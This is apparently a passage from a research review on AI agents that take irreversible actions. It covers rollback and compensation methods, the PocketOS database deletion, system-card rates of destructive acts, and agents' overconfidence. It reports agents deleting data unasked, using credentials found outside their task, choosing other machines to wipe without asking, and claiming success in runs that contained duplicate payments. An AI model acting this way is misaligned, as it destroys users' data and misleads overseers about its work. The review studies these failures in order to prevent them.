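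In *Leave No Trace* (2017), Eysenbach and colleagues trained an agent both to do its task and to return to its starting state. Its estimate of how well it could return served as a warning against states it might be unable to leave. Krakovna and colleagues used a measure called relative reachability to penalise an agent for cutting itself off from states it could otherwise have reached. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict which of two states tends to come first. If one nearly always comes first, the change between them is probably hard to reverse.

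These methods give a graded estimate without hand-written labels, but they learn it from experience of the environment. An agent can safely practise deletions in a simulator, but not on a company's live payroll database. Most of the recent systems for language-model agents instead save states in advance or rely on a list of what each tool does.

### Checkpoints of context and files

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. They found more research on storing and retrieving that information than on governing, recovering or deleting it, and they call rollback the rarest capability.

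*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent return to an earlier state. Each time the model makes a decision, the software saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and the files in its working folder. A stuck agent can ask to rewind, choose a checkpoint from a list and write a note about what it has learned. The software then restores the context and files to that point and adds the note to the context.

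In one task, an agent had to repair an astronomy software library and catalogue some images, while leaving six deliberately malformed test files unchanged. It ran the cataloguing program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. The outcome depended on how the agent could recover:

- An agent that could only carry on made new malformed files. They did not match the originals, and it met nine of the ten requirements.
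- An agent that started over after each failure got the original files back but also lost its finished repairs. After 26 restarts, it met eight.
- An agent with AgentRewind went back to just before the cataloguing step, kept its repairs and met all ten.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks, and also removed one part of it at a time.

| Version | Tasks completed |
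|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Context restored, but not files | 43.9% |
| Files restored, but not context | 65.9% |
| Both restored, but no note | 51.2% |

Restoring the context without the files was worse than never rewinding, probably because the context no longer matched the files. Removing the note was also worse, which fits Gumaan's finding that small models tend to repeat a failed call when all trace of it disappears from their context.

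The gain of more than 25 points is probably larger than an ordinary user would see. Zhuang and colleagues built the benchmark themselves. Its feedback after each failed submission identified the requirement the agent had missed, so the agent did not have to discover on its own that something was wrong. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which they did not build, rewinding raised the success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%, a difference of about four tasks.

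AgentRewind restores only the files in the working folder, so it cannot undo a network request or a change in an outside service. *Planarian* (2026) describes a similar system that also saves and restores remote environments, but a bank or an email provider is unlikely to let a customer's agent roll back the company's records.

Restoring a checkpoint also requires choosing the right one. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, describe an agent that saves an approved version of a document and then an experimental version that fails a required check. If a tool call then fails, software that restores the newest checkpoint brings back the rejected version. The agent might later repair it and finish the task, and the final document would not show that the wrong checkpoint had been restored. Restoring an earlier context also doesn't correct instructions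 that were wrong from the start. This is one reason it would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined.

### Keeping the lesson but not the old facts

Some of what an agent learned before a rollback is still true afterwards, and some is not. If the agent found a key in a drawer and picked it up, the rollback puts the key back. It is still useful for the agent to remember where it found the key, but it would be wrong to believe it still has it.

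*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) bases a method called Rollback-Induced Reflection on this distinction. The method's memory holds the goal, facts about the environment, earlier progress and an analysis of the last failure, but not the agent's current situation, which comes from the restored checkpoint.

A reviewer, which is the same language model with a different prompt, decides whether to roll back. It examines the run whenever the agent requests a review, and also at intervals that shorten when the run seems to be going badly. To roll back, it first picks out the stretch of the trajectory that probably contains the error, then looks there for the latest checkpoint before the obstacle appeared, so that the agent loses as little good work as possible.

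The table shows success rates for DeepSeek-V3 in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments.

| Method | Success rate | Rollbacks per task |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, with no recovery method | 67.9% | – |
| GA-Rollback, an earlier method | 53.5% | 2.9 |
| Lessons without rollback | 70.5% | – |
| Rollback without lessons | 69.4% | 1.3 |
| Rollback-Induced Reflection | 76.8% | 0.9 |

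Rollback and lessons each added a point or two alone but almost nine points together. DeepSeek-V3 performed much worse with GA-Rollback than with no recovery method. GA-Rollback rolled back three times as often as the new method, and a rollback at the wrong time discards correct steps along with wrong ones.

Across three benchmarks, Rollback-Induced Reflection beat the best alternative by an average of 3.0 to 6.6 points, depending on the model. The one exception was on GAIA, a set of research questions, where *Reflexion* did slightly better with the strongest model. ScienceWorld and the household simulation ALFWorld can return to any earlier state, and for GAIA, Yu and colleagues restored the files in the agent's workspace. The results therefore provide little evidence about actions with effects outside the software's control.

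### Compensating transactions

When nobody can restore the earlier state, an agent may still be able to compensate for what it did. In 1987, database researchers worked out a method for this called a saga. A saga splits a long job into steps and pairs each step with an action that compensates for it. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order. For example, software arranging a trip might book a flight, then a hotel, then a car. If no car is available, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

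SagaLLM, which Chang and Geng introduced in 2025, applies sagas to language-model agents. According to Kang and colleagues, it writes the compensating actions when it builds the plan and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS, which they attribute to Chen and colleagues, groups actions into limited transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. A separate undo agent keeps a list of the actions taken. The system decides whether to keep or reverse a transaction by measuring how severe the problem is.

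Writing the compensating action before the action itself shows early which steps have none. But SagaLLM relies on the language model to get the compensation right, and that model's errors are what the system is supposed to handle. The compensating action can also fail or come too late. If a hotel's free cancellation ends at noon, a plan written in the morning contains a compensation that no longer works in the afternoon. Compensation also leaves part of the effect behind. For example, a customer who gets a refund for a double charge may already have paid an overdraft fee.

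### Searching for a way back before acting

Kang and colleagues turn the search for a way back into a check before each action. Their system, POLAR, relies on a hand-written list of how each tool's effects can be reversed. When an agent proposes a call that would change something, POLAR looks for a sequence of calls that would undo it and scores each step:

- A step with an exact inverse scores w, which is the confidence that the list's author has in that entry, up to 1.
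- A step that is reversible only under some condition, such as a time limit, scores w if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.
- A compensating step scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss is a number for what cannot be recovered, such as a cancellation fee.
- A step that uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system, scores 0.

An undo sequence scores only as high as its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sequence consists of an exact inverse with w = 0.95, and a cancellation with w = 0.95 and a loss of 0.3. The inverse scores 0.95 and the cancellation scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.665, so the sequence scores 0.665 and POLAR blocks the call.

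Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. POLAR raised the average score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. The two stronger models lost points on those tasks, and they lost more than 0.2 points on the shop tasks. A simplified version of SagaLLM's approach improved on the unguarded agent in seven combinations.

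One plausible reason for the losses is that customers often ask for actions that are hard to reverse, such as placing or canceling an order, and a service agent that refuses isn't doing its job. The gains are hard to interpret because a weak agent makes many wrong changes, so blocking some of its calls at random might also help. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't separate the value of the search from the value of blocking, or measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

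POLAR never tests whether the undo sequence works. Its list may contain a mistake, and the situation may change between the check and the recovery. Waghmare and Sufi's Git and database experiments show that an undo step that looks correct can fail when someone else has been working in the meantime.

### Payments made twice

Rolling back an agent can cause a new error if its effects on the outside world are not also undone. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give the example of an agent that sends $500 to Bob and then crashes. The software restores a checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent's context has no record of the payment and the agent pays Bob again.

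Banks have a standard defence against duplicate payments. Each request carries a unique reference, often called an idempotency key, and the bank makes only one payment per reference. This works for ordinary programs, which send the same request when they try again. But a language model writes the request afresh and may invent a new reference, in which case the bank treats the request as a new payment. In the experiment, which used a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the 10 without one. Zheng and colleagues propose a log of irreversible actions that the software would check after each restoration, but they had not yet built it.

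Some recovery systems avoid repeating completed actions when they restore an agent. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) sets out formal rules for what software must preserve when it resumes an interrupted agent, and describes a system called Crab that gives a restored agent stored responses from completed actions. AgentRewind similarly takes the results of steps before a checkpoint from its log instead of running them again. But it removes later steps from the agent's context, so if the agent made a payment after the checkpoint, nothing in the restored context shows this unless the agent mentions it in the note.

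An agent can also pay twice without any rollback if a payment request times out and it retries without knowing whether the money has moved. *UndoBench* (2026) uses interruptions like this to test recovery separately from the ability to do the task. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studies them in 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services.

The strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs when the service had already acted and they could look up the result, but in 56% of runs when the first request was still on its way. Checking could not have prevented these repeats, because until a delayed request arrives, every lookup gives the same result as if the request had been lost. An agent that always resends lost requests will sometimes resend delayed ones, unless it knows the longest possible delay and waits that long before resending.

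Li found that modifying the tools prevented far more duplicates than waiting did. When every tool that changed something accepted an idempotency key, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had left the key out of its first request or changed it when retrying. The restored agents that paid Bob twice made the same mistake, which suggests that the surrounding software should store the key where a rollback cannot erase it.

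The agents' own reports were a poor way to detect duplicates, because the agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of the runs that contained one. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged twice. An idempotency key can prevent the second charge, but it doesn't help with a single payment to the wrong account, which is recovered only if the bank or the recipient returns it.

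## Why does criticism after the fact not repair an irreversible action?

An agent that pays the wrong account may notice a minute later and describe its mistake perfectly, but the description does not bring the money back. Recognising an error and repairing its effects are separate steps, and some actions have effects that nobody can repair.

### The argument from irreversibility

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

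1. A critique changes the agent's internal state, by adding text to its context or memory.
2. Repairing the world state, whether by restoring it or by compensating for the change, takes a further action outside the agent.
3. For some effects, nobody has such an action available.
4. Therefore, even a perfect critique leaves those effects in place.

The first two premises follow almost directly from the definitions. If an agent notices that it has misnamed a file, this critique can lead it to rename the file, but only the renaming fixes the error. The third premise is the one worth disputing because it is a claim about the world. It holds when an agent has deleted the only copy of signed invoices, or when a customer has already read a list of salaries. Whether it holds for other actions depends on backups, permissions and the other means of recovery described earlier.

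An action can also become irreversible while the agent is working on something else. In the earlier payroll example, a critique on Thursday could still lead to a complete repair of the wrong bank details, but the same critique on Saturday could not, because the payment run had already happened.

Late reflection is still useful. If the disk-cleaning agent realises what was in "exports-old", it can leave the next folder alone, warn the finance team before the auditors arrive, and store a lesson for its next task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar case from the company's internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol. A user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The agent could not find machines with those names, so it chose three others without asking, killed their running processes and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged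 that unsaved work on one of them might be gone, and stopped when the user objected. The user then knew where to look for losses, but the admission did not restore any of the work.

### How the risk builds up over a long run

In the model of long tasks by Wang and colleagues, an agent always had some chance to repair an error before it became final. Suppose instead that some errors are final as soon as they happen. With invented numbers, let an agent make an error on 2% of its steps, let one error in ten be irreversible, and let the agent repair all the others. The chance of an irreversible error is then 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2% per step, and over N steps the chance of at least one is

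1 − (1 − 0.002)^N.

Over 200 steps, this comes to 33%, so about a third of runs do permanent damage even though the agent repairs nine out of ten errors. Better repair cannot lower that figure, because in this example the agent already repairs every error that can be repaired.

A check before each action can lower the chance of an irreversible error. If the check stops 80% of these errors, the chance per step falls from 0.2% to 0.04%, and the chance of at least one over 200 steps falls to about 8%.

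| Steps in the run | No check before acting | Check stops 80% of irreversible errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 200 | 33.0% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 86.5% | 33.0% |

With the check, the agent can take 1,000 steps at the same risk it would otherwise run in 200, but the risk still grows with every step. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) applies the same formula to robots that learn without anyone resetting their surroundings. If the chance of entering an unrecoverable state at each step never drops below some fixed level, however small, the robot will eventually enter one.

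Their experiments also separate the effect of irreversibility from that of task difficulty. In one, a simulated robot arm moved objects around a table. As the researchers set the target positions closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with an object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. They then added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but the arm never lost one for good. These robots learned by trial and error and did not use language models, so the percentages are weak evidence about an office agent. But the comparison shows that the same error rate can cause severe permanent loss or none, depending on whether the arm can retrieve what leaves the table.

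The simple formula also assumes errors are independent, but Rahman and colleagues found that agents' mistakes cluster. At the same average error rate, clustering would put more irreversible errors into fewer runs, so fewer than 33% of runs would be damaged, but the damage in each would tend to be worse. The 80% is also a generous assumption. An agent that rereads its plan to delete "exports-old" will probably approve it again, because the folder listing still doesn't mention the invoices.

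### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live production database that PocketOS's customers depend on. The fullest description comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

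The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found that some login credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's cloud provider, Railway. This required an API token, a string of characters that authorises a program's requests, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also authorised deleting volumes.

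The agent then sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which turned out to hold the production data. Railway's software accepted the request without asking for confirmation, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted too. The newest other backup Crane could find was three months old.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had records of their bookings. PocketOS restored the old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

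Reports conflict on how much of the data was recovered. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* described a partial restoration with significant gaps, and Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months. But on 27 April Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes this message and describes the data as restored "apparently in full". In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the customer was back online "with all their data".

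The gloomier reports most likely describe the situation before Railway's recovery. Crane confirmed that Railway had recovered the data, even though he had just criticised the company at length and contacted lawyers. The claim that the recovery was complete rests mainly on the word of Railway, which has an interest in saying so. Abdelwahab mentions that Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups "look unavailable" in its dashboard, but does not specify which copy the company used.

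The agent and Crane therefore could not reverse the deletion with the means they had on Friday, but Railway could. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the deletion would belong in R3, where recovery depends on another party. Nobody could undo the disruption to the rental companies on Saturday. The agent had meanwhile written a detailed criticism of its own conduct, but this did not help recover the data.

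### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence of the cause

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume or read Railway's documentation. It quoted a rule against destructive commands and concluded, "I violated every principle I was given".

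Much of this sounds accurate, and some of it can be checked. The agent's log would show whether it opened the documentation before the deletion. But the log can't confirm that a mistaken assumption about staging caused the request. Even if the agent wrote down that assumption beforehand, it might not be the real reason.

The model answered Crane by generating text that fitted the conversation so far, which included his question and presumably the deletion and the rules. A different model that had never touched the database could have written much the same confession from the same conversation. Silver and colleagues relied on a similar fact when they had models continue from inserted errors. The model may have had some real access to its earlier decision, but a plausible reconstruction would read just like a true report, so a reader can't tell them apart from the text alone.

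The question also prompts the agent to name a fault, because a founder who has lost his database is asking for one. Models that reviewed correct answers often found faults when the prompt told them to look for some. In a case reported in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the agent began its apology with "You're right to be angry" and blamed its "own carelessness". That explanation doesn't identify which part of the context led to the deletion.

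Even reasoning that a model writes before it answers can omit what influenced the answer. OpenAI tested this with moral questions in which the user suggested an answer. GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the question without mentioning that the suggestion had affected its conclusion, whereas the older GPT-5.5 frequently mentioned it. This is only indirect evidence about PocketOS, because it concerns another developer's models and a different kind of task. Still, there is no better reason to think an explanation is complete when a model writes it after the event, in reply to an accusation.

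A stronger test would restore a copy of the agent and its environment to the moment before the deletion, then run the agent many times, changing one thing at a time. If the agent didn't delete the volume when the credentials matched, but still deleted it after reading the documentation, the missing documentation would be a poor explanation for the deletion. OpenAI already does something similar to compare models. It restarts recorded coding sessions partway through, has another model imitate the tools' responses, and counts how often each model misbehaves.

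The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised treating the details with caution, because some came from the chatbot. Details also changed as news outlets retold the story. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reported that the agent had misread an instruction to "clean up unused resources". Crane's post mentions no such instruction, and the confession he published includes the line "you never asked me to delete anything".

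The confession can still be useful as a list of precautions to test. Whatever caused the deletion, it would have been sensible to read the documentation, check which environments use a volume and ask Crane beforehand.

### Deletions reported in September and October 2026

Even the basic facts of an incident can be hard to establish. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, published on 25 September 2026, covers a developer's claim that Anthropic's Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The claim comes from a Reddit post that no longer exists, so it remains an allegation.

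In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of a finished season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an agent with access to the production server had deleted it. TV4, the broadcaster that commissioned the series, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. The backup system had also failed. The raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the season again, but they lost months of work and the planned broadcast date.

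### How often do agents take destructive actions?

News reports can't be used to work out how often agents cause damage, because nobody reports the runs without any. The best available figures come from system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a model before release.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, sales and project-management software. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complex, but every task had a safe solution. It tested each model with and without a confirmation policy, an instruction on when the agent must get the user's approval. The table shows the rates of four kinds of unwanted outcome for GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, Astra.

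| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The first row suggests that a rule about asking first can prevent many deletions. Two smaller versions of GPT-5.6 also went from 2.4% to zero with the policy. But the true rates may be above zero. If a model took no destructive action in 300 independent trials, for example, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. OpenAI does not give the number of trials with these results.

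The other rows matter as much for irreversibility, because leaked data and payments may also be impossible to take back. The "destructive" category covers neither, and the confirmation policy did much less to prevent them. For Astra, it left the rate of misdirected data essentially unchanged. A developer who looked only at deletions would wrongly conclude that the problem had disappeared.

The measured rate also depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card includes a separate evaluation in which a coding agent must finish a task without overwriting a user's changes to the same files. Sol scored 0.83 for leaving the user's work alone, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88. If these scores are shares of trials, Sol overwrote something in about 17% of them, compared with its 2.9% rate of destructive actions in the workplace tests. When the agent also had to complete the task correctly, both models scored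 0.44.

Anthropic's tests show a similar decline in failures across model generations. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time in an evaluation of destructive actions on production systems. Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, failed 8.2% of the time, and Mythos Preview 0.8%. Anthropic and OpenAI used different evaluations, so these results can't be used to rank their models against each other. Anthropic acknowledges that its later model Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions.

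All of these tests contain traps, so they probably overstate the rate in ordinary work. OpenAI also replayed internal coding sessions, which are closer to real use, and Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. In the GPT-5.6 card, that level of severity includes deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI describes the overall rate as very low, but a low rate can still matter across many tasks. If an agent destroyed something in one task out of 10,000, a company that ran 10,000 tasks a week would see this happen about once a week.

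*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* objects to drawing broad conclusions about a model's alignment from tests of everyday use. That criticism is reasonable, since a model may behave well in familiar tasks and badly in a new one. The rates are still useful for the narrower purpose of comparing models, or instructions, on the same test.

### Did the fault lie in permissions and backups?

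The PocketOS deletion could instead be blamed on poor infrastructure. Crane himself says that a token for managing domains should not have been able to delete a database, and that backups should not have been on the same volume as the original. He also argues that the written rules in an agent's instructions are only advice, and that the provider's software has to enforce limits.

Railway accepts part of this. People who deleted a volume through its dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested directly by a program took effect immediately. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. He disputes Crane's claim that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all and lists narrower types, but concedes that Railway did not make the choice clear when users created a token.

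The objection is right that the delay would have prevented most of the harm. The agent could still have sent the same request for the same bad reason, but Crane could have cancelled it. The delay works like the shelf below the table in Shaik and Venkataraman's experiment. But this supports the argument from irreversibility, because the improvement comes from adding a means of repair, which a more thorough confession would not have provided.

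Both the agent's choice and the infrastructure contributed to the deletion. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and it went looking for a token that its task did not require. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, and so would asking Crane first. PocketOS was not the only case in which an agent searched for credentials. In another of OpenAI's internal examples, a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a data-processing job running, and the agent searched hidden folders for stored credentials and copied them to another machine without permission. An operator therefore has to consider every credential that an agent can find, including those that nobody gave it.

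A delay helps only if someone notices a wrong deletion within 48 hours, and a provider cannot offer the same protection for an email that a customer has already opened. Railway's newer connection limits an agent to a fixed set of tools, but the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong volume, so Abdelwahab's claim that the limit means it cannot "go rogue" is too strong.

### Don't people make the same errors?

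The argument applies equally to people, so it does not depend on agents being more careless. People also delete production databases, and an administrator's honest report on the accident does not restore the data.

Abdelwahab argues that agents differ from people. He says people know why they are running a command, understand that production matters more than staging, and stop to ask for help after a mistake, while an agent tends to continue and may make things worse. He offers no data for the comparison, and there is no human recovery rate on the same tasks to compare with the one Rahman and colleagues measured. The internal example in which Sol stopped only after the user objected fits his description, but it is a single case.

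There is better evidence for a difference in the safeguards that people and agents had. Railway already required people using its dashboard to confirm a deletion and gave them two days to reverse it, presumably because people make mistakes. The agent used a route that had neither safeguard. Organisations that rely on such safeguards for experienced staff have at least as much reason to provide them for agents.

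An agent's speed also leaves other people less time to intervene. A colleague may have time to question an administrator who is preparing to delete a database, but hardly anyone could have intervened during the nine seconds at PocketOS. An agent can also take hundreds of steps while its user is away, so even if its error rate per step matched a person's, more of its errors could become final before anyone looked. How much checking is worth the delay depends on the stakes and the chance of error.

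## Does an agent's confidence track whether it is right?

The easiest way to estimate how likely an agent is to be wrong is to ask it. On coding tasks, the answer is of little use, because agents expect to succeed far more often than they do and are nearly as confident when they fail as when they succeed. In simulated household and shopping tasks, the confidence they state at the end of a run is much more informative. Signals taken from a model's internal calculations are often more accurate than its stated confidence, but they are also far from reliable.

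### From single answers to whole tasks

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), for "probability that I know", and found that models could often make it. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, extended the idea to agents. They define P(IS), "probability that I succeed", as

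P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M completes task t, given information I).

I is what the model has seen when it is asked for the estimate, so the value for the same task can differ before and after the work.

P(IS) is harder to estimate than P(IK). A model asked for the capital of France either has the answer or doesn't, but whether it can fix a bug also depends on files it has not opened, commands that may fail and mistakes it has not yet made. Small errors in estimating the success rate of single steps also compound over a long task. By the simple formula p^N, an agent that gets 97% of its steps right completes a 50-step task 22% of the time. If it estimated 99% instead, it would predict about 60%. Real agents repair some of their errors, so a good forecast also has to include the chance of noticing them.

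### Estimates before and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines across about four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. Other copies of the same models then estimated the chance of success in three ways:

- Before the work, a copy read the problem and the existing code.
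- After the work, a copy also read the finished patch (the set of changes to the code).
- In a variant of the second condition, the prompt told the copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

None of these copies could run the tests.

| Model and actual success rate | Estimate | Average prediction | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.62 | 0.50–0.75 |
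| | After | 73% | 0.58 | 0.46–0.70 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.55 | 0.42–0.68 |
| Gemini, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.53 | – |
| | After | 77% | 0.51 | – |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.57 | 0.43–0.70 |
| Claude, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.64 | 0.49–0.78 |
| | After | 61% | 0.55 | 0.42–0.67 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.64 | 0.51–0.76 |

The three models' overconfidence is too large to be sampling error. Their average predictions after the work were 34 to 55 points too high, while 100 tasks are enough to estimate a success rate to within about 10 points. All three models now have successors, so the exact gaps are dated.

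The evidence on discrimination is less precise. GPT's AUROC after the work is 0.58, only slightly above chance, and the intervals are wide because there were few successes (22 for Gemini). Only one of the seven intervals in the table lies entirely above 0.5, so most of these estimates could be no better than chance, though some could also be moderately useful.

Models' preference for their own work may not fully explain their overconfidence, as a reviewer from another developer would probably be overconfident too. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches at 74% on average and Gemini's at 51%, but Gemini rated GPT's patches at 91% and its own at 72%. All four averages were far above the success rates on the full set of tasks.

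### Why a finished patch may mislead

All three models' confidence separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than in an ordinary review afterwards, even though the models had less information beforehand. None of the differences is statistically significant, and because the models worked on the same 100 tasks, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent experiments would be.

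If the effect is real, a likely reason is that reviewers of a finished patch focus on how reasonable the code looks instead of how hard the problem is. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the model gave a 45% chance of success because the fix needed the exact name of a setting in Chromium, which qutebrowser is built on, and it had no reference to look this up in. The copy that reviewed the patch found the logic sound and gave 82%, but sound logic didn't show that the setting name was right, and the patch failed.

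The reviewer was also the same model that had written the patch, so it may simply have repeated its own misreading of the problem.

### Confidence during a run

An agent whose confidence dropped when a run was going wrong could stop early or ask for help. To test whether confidence drops in this way, Kaddour and colleagues had a model read each run a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and estimate the chance of success each time.

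| Model | Average prediction at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run | AUROC at the same points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Confidence fell in all three cases, in both successful and failed runs. The average estimates for the two groups stayed within five points of each other. GPT's average moved much closer to its true success rate of 35%, but its AUROC did not improve. Claude's confidence dropped by 46 points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones, so an operator who stopped the runs with the largest drops would have lost more of the successful ones. Gemini's AUROC rose, but with 22 successes this may be chance.

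In an earlier study, confidence moved the other way. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked OpenAI and Claude models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence first rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which improved their AUROC, a measure of how well confidence separates successes from failures. Their confidence then rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, and their AUROC dropped below where it had started. Most of the OpenAI models got better at separating successes from failures as they worked. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

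The prompts may explain why confidence moved in different directions in the two studies. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent about its own progress, whereas the later study used a separate reader and told it to consider signs of confusion. This is only a guess, because the models and tasks also differed. In both studies, confidence tended to move the same way in successful and failed runs, so an operator can learn little from its direction alone about whether a run will succeed.

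### Asking for bugs instead of confirmation

When the prompt asked for bugs, the average predicted chance of success after the work was done fell by 12 to 15 percentage points. One task was to make OpenLibrary, a book catalogue, return an extra identifier in its search results. The patch, which failed, added the identifier to the list of fields that the software fetches. A copy of the model given the ordinary review prompt thought this sensible and estimated an 85% chance of success. The copy asked to look for bugs followed the data further and found that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the response, so it estimated 25%.

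That example shows a real improvement in judgement, but a model could also lower its average estimate by marking everything down. To check for this, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for patches that worked and for patches that did not. GPT's fell by 11 points for the first group and 12 for the second, so the prompt lowered its confidence without making it better at telling working patches from failing ones. Gemini's fell by 5 and 18 points, and Claude's by 8 and 16. Those gaps suggest that searching for bugs helped these two models tell the patches apart, although neither gap is statistically significant.

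The bug search cost $0.52 per task, against $0.23 for an ordinary review. It also reduced false agreement between the three models. Before the work began, they made the same prediction (success or failure, with a cut-off at 50%) on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those predictions were right. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those cases, so agreement between models was still a poor reason to accept a patch.

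### What rescaling repairs

If GPT always predicts about twice its true success rate, software could correct its figures. A standard method, Platt scaling, uses past results to fit two numbers, a and b, and converts each stated confidence s into

rescaled confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b)).

The usual measure of the result is the expected calibration error. It groups predictions by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, counting larger groups for more. For GPT's ordinary reviews this error was 0.42, and the bug-finding prompt lowered it to 0.30. Platt scaling lowered it to 0.01. (With 100 tasks, a figure that low is flattering if the same tasks served for both fitting and testing.)

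The formula corrects calibration almost completely but does not improve discrimination. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, and the formula preserves that order as long as a is positive, so AUROC stays at 0.58.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent attempts 100 tasks and completes 35.

| Stated confidence | Tasks | Completed | Rescaled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 22 | 37% |
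| 60% | 40 | 13 | 33% |

Rescaling reduces the calibration error from 0.37 to practically zero, because each confidence figure then matches the success rate of its group. The AUROC stays at 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. An operator who accepts only the higher-confidence group still gets 38 failures in 60.

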